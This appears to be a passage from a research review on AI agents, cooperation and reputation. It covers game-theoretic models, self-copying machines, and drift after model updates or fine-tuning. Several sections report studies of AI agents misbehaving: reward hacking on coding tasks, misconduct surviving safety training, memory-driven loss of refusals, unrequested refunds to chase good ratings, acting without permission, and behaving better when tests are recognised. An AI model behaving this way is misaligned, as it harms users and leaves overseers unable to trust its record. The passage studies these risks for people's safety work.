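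Ao and Wu also consider letting each person see the partner's AI and refuse to deal, which gives both people a fallback payoff o. Everybody can then choose the constrained AI and refuse anyone who has not. If o = 0.5, a selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would get 0.5 instead of 3, so he stays with the constrained one. Selfish people and conditional cooperators both earn 3, so selection no longer works against the cooperators.

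This outcome depends on what people expect of one another. If nobody refuses anybody, the earlier pattern is also an equilibrium. One in six users of the unconstrained AI is then a conditional cooperator, so dealing with a user of that AI is worth 6/6 = 1 to an adopter. Refusing gives her only 0.5, so she keeps accepting these users, although most of them exploit her.

Refusal can even put conditional cooperators at a disadvantage they would not otherwise have. Suppose only 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, and all of them choose the constrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone else, while selfish people deal with one another. Conditional cooperators then earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95. Without the right to refuse, nobody would have adopted the constrained AI and both types would have earned 1. Even with that right, conditional cooperators never earn more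 than selfish people in any equilibrium that Ao and Wu allow.

### Commitments that are harder to exploit

The constrained AI is easy to exploit because it cooperates with everybody, including people it could recognise as a threat. An AI could instead follow a rule to cooperate only with AIs that follow the same rule. With the same payoffs, its users would get 3 from each other and 1 from anyone else, while a person with an unconstrained AI would get 1 from everybody. Even selfish people would then choose this AI, and both types of people would earn 3.

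Ao and Wu acknowledge earlier work on this idea. Tennenholtz (2004) showed that programs able to read each other's code can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Cooper and colleagues (2025) developed versions that simulate the other program instead of comparing code word for word. Such programs need much more information about each other than a name and version number.

The order of moves also matters. In the trust game, even a selfish second mover earns 0.66 instead of 0.33 by choosing an AI that always rewards trust, provided first movers can see this constraint. This works because a first mover who trusts him has no later chance to exploit his commitment. If first movers see the constraint in only a share λ of encounters and trust everybody in the rest, he earns more with the constrained AI when λ is above 0.51, the same threshold that trustworthy types had to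 pass in Schliffke's model. So the self-defeating cycle is a greater threat to AI agents that act at the same time as their partners than to those that move second, such as sellers or contractors.

However, such an AI would let selfish sellers earn as much as sellers with a conscience, as the courts do in Güth and Ockenfels's model, so it would not make people more trustworthy.

### Machines that copy themselves

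Ao and Wu's AI spreads only when people choose it. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which machines make new machines and load their own software onto them. The software determines how many copies a machine makes before it starts producing goods for people. People control how much electricity each machine gets and buy and sell machines on a market.

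Suppose a machine can produce 1.5 units in its lifetime. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and 0.5 units of goods for people. A copying error then creates machines that first make 1.1 copies of themselves, leaving 0.4 units for people. If both kinds get the same electricity, the number of new machines grows by 10 per cent per generation while the number of efficient machines stays the same.

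If buyers understand the software perfectly, market prices can stop the spread of machines that copy themselves too much, because buyers pay nothing for them. A firm that owns one cannot sell the extra copies, so it gives the machine less electricity, and the type dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that some sets of prices make the efficient economy stable. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

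More surprisingly, they reach the same bleak result when buyers can observe how many copies a machine makes with any error, however small. Suppose the error is never more than 1 per cent and large errors are steadily rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.0001 copies has an advantage of 0.01 per cent, but buyers detect its excess only 0.005 per cent of the time. Halving the excess halves the advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. For a small enough excess, the advantage is always greater than the risk.

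The theorem gives the direction of change but not its speed. Even if buyers scrap every machine they catch, the fastest-spreading variant in this example makes 1.0001 copies and takes about 14,000 generations to double in number. People might improve their monitoring in that time. But Hendrycks expects AI systems to modify themselves as often as thousands of times an hour. At that rate, 14,000 generations could pass within a day.

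The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to the 1 per cent limit were equally likely, which the theorem rules out, buyers would catch the same machine 0.5 per cent of the time. That is far more than its advantage of 0.01 per cent, so the proof would fail. "Any imperfection" is therefore too strong a summary, although real monitoring errors seldom have a sharp limit.

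Transparency protects people here because buyers can act on what they learn by paying less and cutting the electricity. Users of Ao and Wu's constrained AI can act on what they learn only if they can refuse a partner.

### AI partners that people imitate

AI agents can also change people's behaviour by dealing with them directly. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) and a later paper by an overlapping team (Zimmaro and colleagues, 2024) compare two kinds of AI partner in a population of people who imitate one another. A Samaritan AI cooperates with everybody. A discriminatory AI recognises what each person is about to do, then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Neither kind changes its behaviour, and the AIs' share of the population, α, is fixed.

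In the donation game, discriminatory AIs give cooperators an extra αb on average, where α is the AIs' share of the population, while helping others lowers a cooperator's payoff by c. Cooperation therefore spreads when αb exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, these AIs must make up more than a third of the population. Alger and Weibull found the same condition for meetings between people of the same type, with σ in place of α.

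Samaritan AI helps defectors as much as cooperators, so a cooperator still earns 1 less than a defector. But Samaritan AIs also serve as role models, because people sometimes imitate a partner who earns less than they do. A defector may imitate an AI that cooperates, while a cooperator never meets an AI that defects. When people respond only weakly to differences in payoff, this one-way influence can be enough for cooperation to spread. A discriminatory AI cannot be a role model, because each person sees it do only what she does herself.

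Booker and colleagues' equations for a very large population give the following long-run results for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Chance of imitating someone who earns 1 less | AI share of the population | People who cooperate, with Samaritan AI | People who cooperate, with discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 27% | 40% | 39% | 100% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.5% | 100% |

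(These figures use the paper's general formula. Its simplified threshold for Samaritan AI does not follow from that formula.) In simulations with 100 people, Samaritan AI also did better when imitation was nearly random, and discriminatory AI did better when people looked closely at payoffs. On grids and networks, Samaritan AI produced high cooperation only when people paid little attention to payoffs.

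The first row calls for some caution because people who imitate almost at random will pick up any behaviour that a group of unchanging agents keeps showing them. AIs that always defected would spread defection in the same way.

Discriminatory AI has to recognise people's intentions, and the main model assumes it does so perfectly. If it misjudges one person in five, cooperators gain only 0.6αb from it, and the AI has to make up 56 per cent of the population instead of 33 per cent.

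Neither kind of AI has to attract users in this model. In the second row of the table, a Samaritan AI gives away 1 in each encounter with a person and gets back about 0.2, so somebody would have to pay to keep it running. A discriminatory AI earns 2 from every cooperator and loses nothing to defectors. If people had to choose and fund these agents, discriminatory AIs would probably last longer, even in a population where Samaritan AIs did more for cooperation.

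### Models without field data

None of these papers uses field data on which AI agents people adopt, or on how using them changes people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the evolution of delegation to AI as an open area of research, including whether delegating makes people more or less cooperative and honest. It also notes that models usually treat AI agents as independent of each other, although a single company may own many of them. If one company supplied most of the agents in a market, a single decision by that company could change the mix of agents more than years of users' choices.

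In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), cited by Ao and Wu, people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or examples to learn from than when they had to specify each action. The machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. This gives some support to Hendrycks's expectation that people will want agents with loose constraints, but it leaves open whether those agents would keep their users once other people learned to avoid them.

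Adoption records could help separate the two accounts of why constrained agents lose. If Hendrycks is right, constrained agents should lose users from the beginning wherever violations go unpunished, whereas if Ao and Wu are right, they should first gain users among people who want to cooperate, then lose them as selfish conduct spreads. The second pattern may be hard to observe, because Ao and Wu assume that preferences change slowly while the two AIs on offer stay the same. Companies now replace their AI products within months, so they would probably redesign a constraint that exposed its users to exploitation long before those users' preferences had changed. The possibility of redesign also makes the constraint a weaker commitment, since a partner who relies on it today cannot be sure that it will survive the next round of training.

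## When an agent changes after earning its reputation

An agent's next update may change the conduct that earned its record, so partners who rely on that record run the same risk as partners who rely on an AI's constraint. Most of the theory assumes this doesn't happen. In Masuda and Nakamura's model, sellers either always deliver or never do, and in Schliffke's model, first movers can recognise a partner because his type never changes.

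An agent built on a language model can change while keeping its name and record. Its developer may replace the underlying model with a new version. The company that operates the agent may fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) or rewrite the agent's instructions. The agent may also store notes on past dealings and follow them in later ones.

An agent that cheats after a good record has not necessarily changed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had models play ten-round games whose length was known in advance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round, more than half the time up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. A fixed strategy explains this pattern, and a partner who knew the strategy could have predicted the last round. Behavioural drift is harder to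 anticipate, because the agent no longer has the disposition that produced its earlier conduct.

### Trading on an old record

As an illustration, take an agent with 100 good dealings and no bad ones. After an update that nobody else knows about, it exploits every partner. Buyers begin with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of honest dealing between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After g good and n bad dealings, they expect the next one to be good with probability

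(g + 1)/(g + n + 2).

With the usual payoffs, other agents trust the agent while their estimate of its chance of dealing fairly exceeds 0.5. After 100 good dealings and 99 exploitations, the estimate is 101/201, so they still trust it. The hundredth exploitation lowers the estimate to exactly 0.5, and they stop.

Buyers who look only at the last ten dealings react sooner, because each exploitation also pushes a good dealing out of view. After five exploitations their estimate is 6/12, and they stop buying. But honest agents fare worse with a short record. The table compares the agent that turned exploitative with an honest agent whose dealings fail by accident one time in five.

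| Dealings that buyers can see | Exploitations before they stop trusting | Chance that they refuse the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 1 | 36% |
| Last 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Last 10 | 5 | 3.3% |
| Last 20 | 10 | 0.3% |
| All, starting from 100 | 100 | Practically zero |

As in Masuda and Nakamura's market, an honest agent that buyers refuse cannot improve its record until somebody takes a chance on it.

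Buyers can do better than shortening the record if they know when the update happened. Suppose they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the update replaced the agent with one they know nothing about. One exploitation raises that chance to 34 per cent and lowers their estimate of honest dealing to 0.76. A second raises the chance to 95 per cent and lowers the estimate to 0.29, so they stop buying. If an agent had always failed one time in five, buyers could see two failures in a row after an update and still estimate 0.74, because such failures are normal for it. An agent with a spotless record is most at risk of being refused unfairly if it happens to have two accidents just after an update.

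Even updates that are usually harmless can make old records useless. If each update turns one trustworthy agent in ten exploitative and one exploitative agent in ten trustworthy, a record from before the last five updates gives the wrong type 34 per cent of the time. This is just above the error rate at which exploiters win in Schliffke's model, even among known partners. Five updates need not take long, as Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

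### Why copies of one agent may act differently

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how an agent's conduct forms in one environment and changes in another. They study a lineage, a population of copies of one agent, in which every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

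Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in 20 per cent. A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage is multiplied by mf in a task generation and by m(1 − f) in a rule generation. Its long-run growth rate is

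log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.8. With m = 2, after eight task generations and two rule generations, a lineage with f = 0.8 is 6.9 times its original size. One with f = 0.9 is 4.4 times its original size, one with f = 0.5 has not grown, and one with f = 1 is extinct. Each copy in the fastest-growing lineage gets a reward only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always chooses the task.

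This result depends on the copies sharing the same uncertainty. If the environment affected each copy independently, a lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. If it affects all copies together only half the time, the best share is 0.88. The assumption that a wrong choice leaves no copies is also harsh, since a seller who disappoints one customer usually keeps others.

Where the result holds, copies of the same agent act differently in identical situations. So one copy's good conduct is evidence of how often the lineage acts well, but the next copy may still act badly.

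### How task-only training undoes good conduct

An agent's designer rarely knows how often people will reward each action. Brennan, Lo and Zhao therefore consider a lineage that learns by counting. Starting from a uniform prior, the share of its copies that break the rule in a given situation is

(times breaking it was rewarded + 1)/(all occasions + 2).

The buyers in the example above used this same formula to judge an agent, and here it determines how the agent itself behaves. Brennan, Lo and Zhao call the process socialization when the rewards come from people.

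Suppose a lineage has met a situation 100 times, and people rewarded it for following the rule every time. It then enters a sandbox, a closed training environment that rewards only task completion. After n exposures to the same situation there, (n + 1)/(n + 102) of its copies break the rule. This share reaches one half after 100 exposures, so reversing the agent's conduct takes as many lessons as people needed to teach it.

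The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each exposure, the chance that the check reveals a violation starts at about 1 per cent and rises by nearly a percentage point with each exposure. After 12 exposures, the evaluator is more likely than not to have seen at least one violation.

| Memory | Lessons from people | Sandbox exposures until half the copies break the rule | Exposures until a first violation is likely |
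|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgetful | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgetful | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Giving an agent 100 times as many lessons delays the reversal by a factor of 100, but delays the first violation by a factor of less than 10. After 1,000 lessons, a single copy is likely to have committed a violation by its 37th exposure. If partners observe 100 copies at once, at least one is likely to have done so by the time each has had 4 exposures. Partners who share reports about many copies can therefore get a warning long before most of the copies have changed.

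The forgetful agent in the table moves its conduct a tenth of the way towards what the environment last rewarded. Seven sandbox exposures are enough to make it favour the conduct rewarded there over what people taught it, however long they taught it. But it also unlearns the sandbox quickly once it is back among people, and it adapts better when their standards change.

An agent that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule does not drift. However, a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule, just as a person who honours small deals may break large ones.

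### When a prohibition is safer

A lineage that learns by counting never completely stops breaking the rule. Even if people always reward following the rule, an evaluator who checks one copy at each exposure would see an average of 4.5 violations in 139 exposures. If the designer starts the agent with a prior equivalent to 10,000 lessons in good conduct, the average falls to 0.014. A fixed prohibition reduces the average to zero, and in this model no later training can undo a prohibition.

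The difference matters most when one violation makes a regulator or operator withdraw every copy. Over 139 exposures, 100 copies with the 10,000-lesson prior have a 0.25 probability of avoiding withdrawal, while copies with a prohibition always avoid it.

But the designer may have prohibited the wrong action. If people reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 exposures on average. When an operator keeps 100 copies running, a lineage that starts with a uniform prior survives 139 exposures with probability 0.92, compared with 0.001 for one with the prohibition. These figures again assume that any copy that makes the wrong choice disappears. If copies that refuse a rewarded task keep some of their business, always observing the rule can be the best policy even when people occasionally reward breaking it.

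A prohibition therefore makes sense when the designer is sure of the rule and breaking it does great damage. In the trust game, keeping both the goods and the payment seems a good thing to prohibit. Prohibitions seem poorly suited to deciding whether a partner's record justifies refusing to help him, since even the leading eight differ on some cases.

Partners also need to know that the prohibition is real. Brennan, Lo and Zhao point out that an instruction to refuse counts as a prohibition only if the agent never takes the forbidden action.

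### What small networks retained

Brennan, Lo and Zhao trained small neural networks to see whether less idealised learners behave in the same way. Each network took two numbers, the stakes of the task and of the rule, and gave a probability of choosing the task. The networks first spent 20,000 generations with human rewards simulated by a formula, meeting each of 144 situations about 139 times. They then spent 3,000 generations in a sandbox, meeting each situation about 21 times.

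Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. In situations where people had never rewarded breaking the rule, networks that kept retraining on their whole history ended up breaking it 12 per cent of the time, close to the 13 per cent for simple counting. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four exposures per situation.

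Other networks learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. In these situations, they kept following the rule every time when they had the whole history, but broke the rule every time after ten exposures when they didn't.

A long memory also preserves bad habits. When the sandbox came first, the predicting networks with a full history still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations among people. The predicting networks without a full history fell below that rate within about 30 generations.

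The results are averages over five runs of very simple networks. Rewards were always recorded correctly, and the agents could not influence whoever judged them. Brennan, Lo and Zhao propose a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it, so nobody yet knows which of these networks a language model resembles.

### Changes from one version to the next

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers and found that cooperation can change a lot between versions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. It rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time.

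Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation across OpenAI's models, ending at 1.5 per cent. Part of that decline may come from model size, because the last figure is for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller kind of model than the one at the start. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. The comparison between the two Mini models does not have this problem, and their cooperation rates differ enough to make the older model's record a poor guide to the newer one.

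Changes in judgement also matter when language models decide who deserves a good reputation. Guo had 20 models review the same scientific papers before the conference made its decisions. On the main sample, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82 per cent of the papers worth accepting, while Opus 5.5 rated only 12 per cent worth accepting. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions, and no paper went from reject to accept. When Guo reran either version on the main sample, only one paper changed between accept and reject.

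The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers. If a platform used such a model to rate sellers, most sellers could get bad ratings after an update even though their behavior hadn't changed. Buyers could still compare sellers rated by the same version.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Partners cannot always tell that an agent has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) mentions that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

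A name that refers to one fixed version of an agent only partly protects against later changes in its behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from June and August under an identifier whose provider promises not to change the model. One part of the measured bias had halved, while a related part stayed the same. The model reasoned before answering 59 per cent of the time in June and every time in the later set-up. The paper's explanation is that the software serving a model can change even if its weights do not.

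*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o found a strong effect in all eight runs in May and none in eight identical runs in June. The paper infers that OpenAI silently updated the model, but an effect of exactly zero in every run could also come from a fault elsewhere in the set-up.

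### Fine-tuning that stays hidden

Operators can change a model's behavior without meaning to. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. He then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would take resources they did not need or accept being switched off. Harmful advice increased both models' self-interest and willingness to carry out harmful requests far more than correct advice did.

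When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of its own training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its conduct worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore expose partners to conduct that never appeared in the agent's record.

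Kaplan also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training made it look well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. An agent's record in one kind of work may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory

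An agent's conduct can also change while its model stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software tasks and write down strategies that had worked. When the agent could read these notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

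Ratings can themselves cause this kind of drift. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. They wrote 40 such histories for sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the business. A seller's public score could therefore keep rising while its agent loses the seller money on unrequested refunds.

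Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared personal-assistant agents that could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. They tested whether the agents leaked information, invented facts or acted without permission. In the final tests, the self-changing agents failed 316 times out of 720 and the fixed agents never failed. However, Das and colleagues had searched for tasks on which only the self-changing agent failed, so the fixed agents' perfect record is a result of how they chose the tests.

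Across all the tasks tried during the search, self-changing agents failed 32 per cent of the time and their twins 24 per cent. This is a fairer comparison, although the search still favoured tasks likely to cause trouble. The self-changing agents also completed more of the final tasks, 47 per cent against 36 per cent. This gives operators a reason to allow such changes, and users who choose agents by results may prefer the ones that drift.

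### Whose record should it be?

Because copies of a model share its faults, buyers can learn of a fault sooner from one record for the whole version than from a separate record for each copy. Suppose 50 copies have each had two good dealings. A buyer who looks only at one copy's record puts the probability of honest dealing at 0.75. If she pools all 100 dealings, she puts it at 0.99.

Suppose an update makes all 50 copies of an agent exploitative. If each copy has a separate record, it can exploit two buyers before it loses trust, for a total of 100 exploitations. If buyers see the last ten dealings across all the copies, and dealings happen one at a time, they stop trusting the copies after five exploitations. Sharing records helps less when copies work simultaneously, since all 50 could exploit a buyer before the first rating appears.

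Pooling the records of several copies becomes misleading once the copies have different instructions or memories. A separate record for each copy captures these differences but takes longer to build. A record of the version captures what its copies share, but an operator could escape a bad record by installing another version, much as a cheat does by taking a new name. A record of the operator avoids this problem and gives the operator a reason to test updates before installing them.

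The developer's record is less informative. Affonso found that the developer predicted a model's cooperation better than its size or generation did. But cooperation among OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 54 per cent, so a buyer who knew only the developer could predict little about how cooperative a particular model would be.

When an agent's version changes, buyers could keep part of the old record. If they count 100 good dealings by the previous version as ten, they start with an estimate of 0.92 and stop buying after ten exploitations. If they ignored the old record, they would start at 0.5 and refuse even an honest new version. How much of the record they should keep depends on how similar the versions are.

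*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) offers some support for keeping part of an agent's reputation after it changes. Most chatbots' scores for the same presidential action differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which those chatbots differed from others on a single day. These are political judgements over less than a month, so they are weak evidence about honesty after a major update.

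### What an agent discloses about itself

Buyers can discount an old record only if they know that the agent has changed. The card that an agent publishes under the Agent2Agent standard helps a little, because a buyer can notice a new version number and treat the old record with more caution. But the card contents that Ao and Wu list don't include the agent's instructions or its accumulated memory, and changes to either can alter its conduct while the version number stays the same.

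A more useful disclosure would include how much the agent's behaviour had changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes running the old and new versions of a system on the same set of requests and reporting the share D on which they act differently. If the old version honoured trust in 95 per cent of test deals and D is 10 per cent, the new one honours it in at least 85 per cent. A buyer who needs only a 50 per cent chance that the agent will honour trust could keep trusting it.

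D counts improvements as well as failures. It also includes some noise, because a model may answer the same request differently when asked twice. Kaplan's method accounts for this by first comparing two samples from an unchanged model.

The test deals also have to resemble real ones, including in their stakes. If a model can recognise a test, it may behave better in it than with real partners. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results but could not rule it out.
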